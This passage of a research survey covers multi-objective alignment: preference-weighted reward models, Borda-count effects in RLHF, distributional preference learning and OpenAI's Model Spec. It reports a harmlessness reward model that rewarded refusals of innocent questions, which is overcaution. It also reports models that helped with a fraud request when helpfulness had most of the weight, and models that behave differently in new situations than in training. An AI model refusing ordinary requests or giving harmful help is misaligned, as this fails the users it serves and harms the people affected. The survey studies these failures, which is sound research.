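The reward models that supply the scores are often small and old. *MAVIS* (2025), which introduces a method for steering a model as it generates text, uses reward models built on GPT-2 for helpfulness and harmlessness and tests on 100 prompts per dataset. Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 reward models for the same two objectives and found a serious flaw in the harmlessness model. It rewarded refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and policies gave such refusals when harmlessness had most of the weight. Another reward model, not used in training, penalised these refusals. The flaw affected every method on that dataset.

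The choice of objectives also limits what we can learn from a test. On assistant replies, Lee and colleagues' reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked pairs of responses the same way only 26% of the time, so there was a clear trade-off to learn. For summary quality and faithfulness, the figure was 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answers at every weight vector, and even separate PPO runs differed only slightly, so a narrow front may be due more to the objectives than to the method.

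Hypervolume hides other faults. In tests by *Swiss-Knife* (2026), Rewarded Soups put five of its seven outcomes on the front, but they were clumped together, which means many changes in the weights would have made little difference to users. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of allocation problems rather than language tasks, points out that a policy can achieve a high hypervolume without being reliable on any single request. In the LambdaMix tests, for example, average scores over many prompts followed the weights, but the scores for one prompt about manipulation in marketing did not. Its harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights, and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

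Researchers usually test their own method against rivals they have adapted or reimplemented, and the rivals often do surprisingly badly. Panacea, PRISM and MOC had each beaten their rivals in their own papers, but in Karouzos and Aletras's experiments on Qwen3.5-9B they reached hypervolumes of 0.691, 0.696 and 0.710, only slightly above the untrained model's 0.685. On Olmo, PRISM and MOC scored below the untrained model.

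Lee and colleagues could not reproduce MO-ODPO's results either. They tried several learning rates, KL penalties and sampling distributions, but the fronts stayed collapsed. They attribute this to their setup. They trained adapters on Llama 2 7B, whereas Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer.

Unequal compute makes the rankings even harder to interpret. MAESTRO used less than half the GPU time of any rival, which makes its lead more impressive. LambdaMix used fewer training responses than the specialists but twice as many trainable parameters as each of them. The latest results also conflict on where to put the preference weights. MAESTRO puts them in the prompt and beat Panacea, which puts them in the parameters. LambdaMix also puts them in the parameters but beat prompting, and neither team tested the other's method.

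## Who should choose the trade-off?

Someone has to set the weights on the objectives, even for a perfect preference-conditioned model, and the designs differ in who does this. With fixed weights or limits, the developer chooses once, before training. With merging or preference-conditioned training, users can choose at every request. When a reward model is trained on many people's comparisons, their judgements determine the trade-off.

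The best argument for letting the developer choose is that a trade-off can affect people other than the user. If users set the weights, a fraudster can choose them and the victim has no say. A fixed choice is also easier to test before release, and the public knows whom to hold responsible for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also argues for writing the rules down. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", what to refuse would be left to the model, and people would have nothing specific to debate.

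The argument for letting users choose is that people usually know their own needs better than a developer does. OpenAI also argues on principle that a company would be settling moral questions for everyone if it trained its models to judge instructions by the company's own view of what is good for society.

Many of these trade-offs affect people who are neither developers nor users, which is the best argument for asking the wider population. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the view that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and found that they largely agreed with its published rules. It made changes based on some of the disagreements, but the company itself decided which changes to make.

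### The choice hidden in one reward model

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons may seem to have avoided the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary training in fact applies a voting rule called Borda count. Their result concerns "hidden context", which is anything that influences a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income. The reward model ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores:

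Borda score of a response = average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward model that can learn any set of scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table adds invented numbers to their example, with 80% of annotators coming from high-income families.

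| Reply | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay: how to write the application essay | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Grant: how to apply for a Pell Grant | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Loans: how student loans work | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

The essay reply has the highest Borda score because 80% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. With the grant reply, high-income students would lose one point and low-income students would gain nine, but a comparison records only which reply someone prefers, not by how much.

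Training a policy then magnifies the majority's preference. If annotators compared only the essay and grant replies, the 80% majority would give the essay reply a lead of log 4, or about 1.4 points. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would produce the essay reply about a million times as often as the grant reply.

Borda count can, however, reject the reply that a majority prefers. If only 60% of annotators had high incomes, the grant reply would win by 0.7 to 0.6, although a majority would still prefer the essay reply to either alternative. Without the loans reply, the essay reply would win again. The outcome therefore depends partly on which other responses the developer includes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a related point from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast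 range of responses, which change as training proceeds.

Annotators can also gain by lying. In the 60% case, if the high-income annotators pretend to prefer the loans reply to the grant reply, the grant reply's score falls to 0.4 and the loans reply's rises to 0.5. The essay reply then wins with 0.6.

Borda count sometimes agrees with average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, which it does not do here. They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. For example, if the grant reply were worth only 4.5 to low-income students, every comparison would have the same result, but the essay reply would have the higher average, 5.0 against 4.9. The average is also not always the right target, since it can give a lot of power to a few people with extreme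 preferences.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In the simpler of its two versions, the reward model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

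Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²) )

The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

The training data does not show who made each comparison, but disagreement among annotators can still be detected from the win rates. Suppose half the annotators love a response and half hate it, so it wins about half its comparisons against both weak and strong opponents. No single score can fit that pattern. If the opponents score 0 and 2, a Bradley-Terry score of 1 predicts win rates of 73% and 27%. A score distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 predicts 54% and 46% (if each opponent's standard deviation is 1), which is much closer to the actual win rates. The best fit therefore gives the contested response a large standard deviation.

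Unlike the disagreement in an ensemble, this spread would remain even with unlimited data.

The team tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which annotators had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In the pooled data, the hidden context is which quality the annotator was judging. Hidden context left 0.89 of the variation in scores unexplained for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, but their figures differ so much that the figures are useful only for comparing datasets within one version.

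The team then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. The reward models scored one safe and one harmful response to each prompt. The cautious versions used the 1st percentile of the predicted score distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
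|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring responses by the lower end of the predicted distribution, which penalises responses that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train policies on these scores, so it is unclear how well this approach would hold up under optimisation.

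Being cautious also means choosing whose judgement counts. If the predicted distributions matched the student example, the bottom 1% would be 5 for the grant reply and 1 for the essay reply, so a rule that compares the bottom 1% would choose the grant reply. But this rule could let any group larger than 1% veto a response that everybody else wants. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest group average, has the same problem. If developers know which question each annotator answered, they can train separate reward models and set the trade-off openly. Distributional preference learning is most useful when nobody recorded that information.

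### A dial that lowers harmlessness

Letting users set the weights makes the trade-off visible, but it also lets them turn harmlessness down. Gupta and colleagues compared three conditioned models on a request for help with a fraud. When harmlessness had a weight of 0.8, all three refused. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, the MO-ODPO model advised against the plan and explained its risks, while a prompt-conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning helped with it. The Rewards-in-Context model also helped, but warned about getting caught. Gupta and colleagues consider that reply partly balanced, though it still contained harmful advice.

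With the same weight of 0.2 on harmlessness, one model gave a safe reply to the prompt and two others gave unsafe ones, so the weight has no fixed meaning across models. A single prompt cannot show how often each model gives harmful help. Gupta and colleagues note that weights can guide outcomes but not guarantee them.

Developers can respond to the objection by restricting the range of weights, but a cap that works for one prompt can fail for another. In the tax example, evasion has the highest total only when helpfulness has a weight above about 0.78, so a cap of 0.7 would rule it out. But suppose that, for another prompt, a harmful reply scores 10 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the best safe reply scores 3 and 8. At a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the harmful reply still has the higher total, 7.3 to 4.5.

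Treating safety as a limit handles this better. If every reply must score at least 6 for harmlessness, both harmful replies are ruled out whatever the weights, and users can still choose between deductions and emigration. The limit has to apply to each reply, not just to the average. It also depends on an accurate harmlessness score, and it restricts people who have good reasons for wanting less caution.

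Developers can also leave low harmlessness weights out of training. Gupta and colleagues drew weights in steps of 0.1 across the whole range, but their method does not require this. A service would still have to reject the omitted weights, because the policy's behaviour at those weights would be unpredictable. None of these restrictions stops someone who has the model's parameters and can retrain it. Merging carries an extra risk, because its helpfulness specialist is a complete model that never received a reward for harmlessness. Anyone who obtained a leaked copy could run it without access to the trade-off setting.

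### Can people state their weights?

User control also assumes that people can express what they want as numbers. Few users could say whether they want a helpfulness weight of 0.6 or 0.7, and the same change in weight can transform the output or barely affect it. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) add in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* that a weight vector covers only the objectives a developer thought to define. If people differ for reasons nobody has identified, no choice of weights represents their preferences.

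Their alternative infers a user's preferences from a few choices between pairs of responses. One network, h₁, turns each choice into a list of numbers. The method averages these lists, and another network, h₂, turns the average into a summary of the user:

z = h₂( average of h₁(chosen response, rejected response) )

The reward model takes z as an input alongside the response. In training, the method repeatedly picks a user, computes z from some of that user's choices and learns to predict that user's other choices. Because it averages over the choices used to compute z, it can work with any number of them. A version based on DPO does without a reward model and uses the choices to rescale the language model's parameters, so one model can adapt to each user without retraining.

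Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested the reward model on an artificial problem with two equally common types of user. The types agree on about half of all pairs and make opposite choices on the rest, so a model that cannot tell them apart is right about 75% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy of an ideal learner, which would identify the user's type from the first pair on which the two types disagree.

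| Choices observed | Accuracy | Ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

Ten choices are few enough for a real user to make, but telling two consistent types of user apart is easier than learning the preferences of real people, who vary in many more ways and are less consistent. A test on written responses also simulated two kinds of user, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest. The test included only pairs on which the two would choose differently, so a single choice was in principle enough to identify the user.

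The method also needs training data that records which choices came from the same person. It does not remove the safety objection, because a user could steer the model towards harm by repeatedly choosing harmful responses. The system needs limits on how far users can reduce harmlessness, whether they state their preferences or a model infers them.

### User choice within a developer's limits

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, shows how a company can divide this authority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits both have set, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI explains the current version, dated October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

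In March 2026, OpenAI described three degrees of user control:

- Users cannot override hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb.
- They can override defaults such as objectivity, but only by asking explicitly.
- They can change tone and style without a direct request, because the model may pick up such preferences from context.

The hard rules resemble limits, and the defaults resemble starting weights that users may change. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the hierarchy is essentially the same in the October version. One rule, on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, has become a default that users can explicitly override.

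The October version also covers inferred preferences. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may take this preference into account if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. But it should not slant its account of a court ruling because the user once mentioned supporting the Democrats. A system that inferred preferences only from choices might learn that slant if the user tended to pick coverage that flattered the party.

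A user's own wishes can also conflict. For example, a user may tell the model not to let them order sweets and later ask for a cake. Under the Spec, the model should check first, but the user can cancel the earlier instruction. thezvi would let users make such instructions harder to cancel.

The Spec states its priorities in words and does not prescribe a training method, so it is not evidence that OpenAI uses any particular multi-objective design. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.
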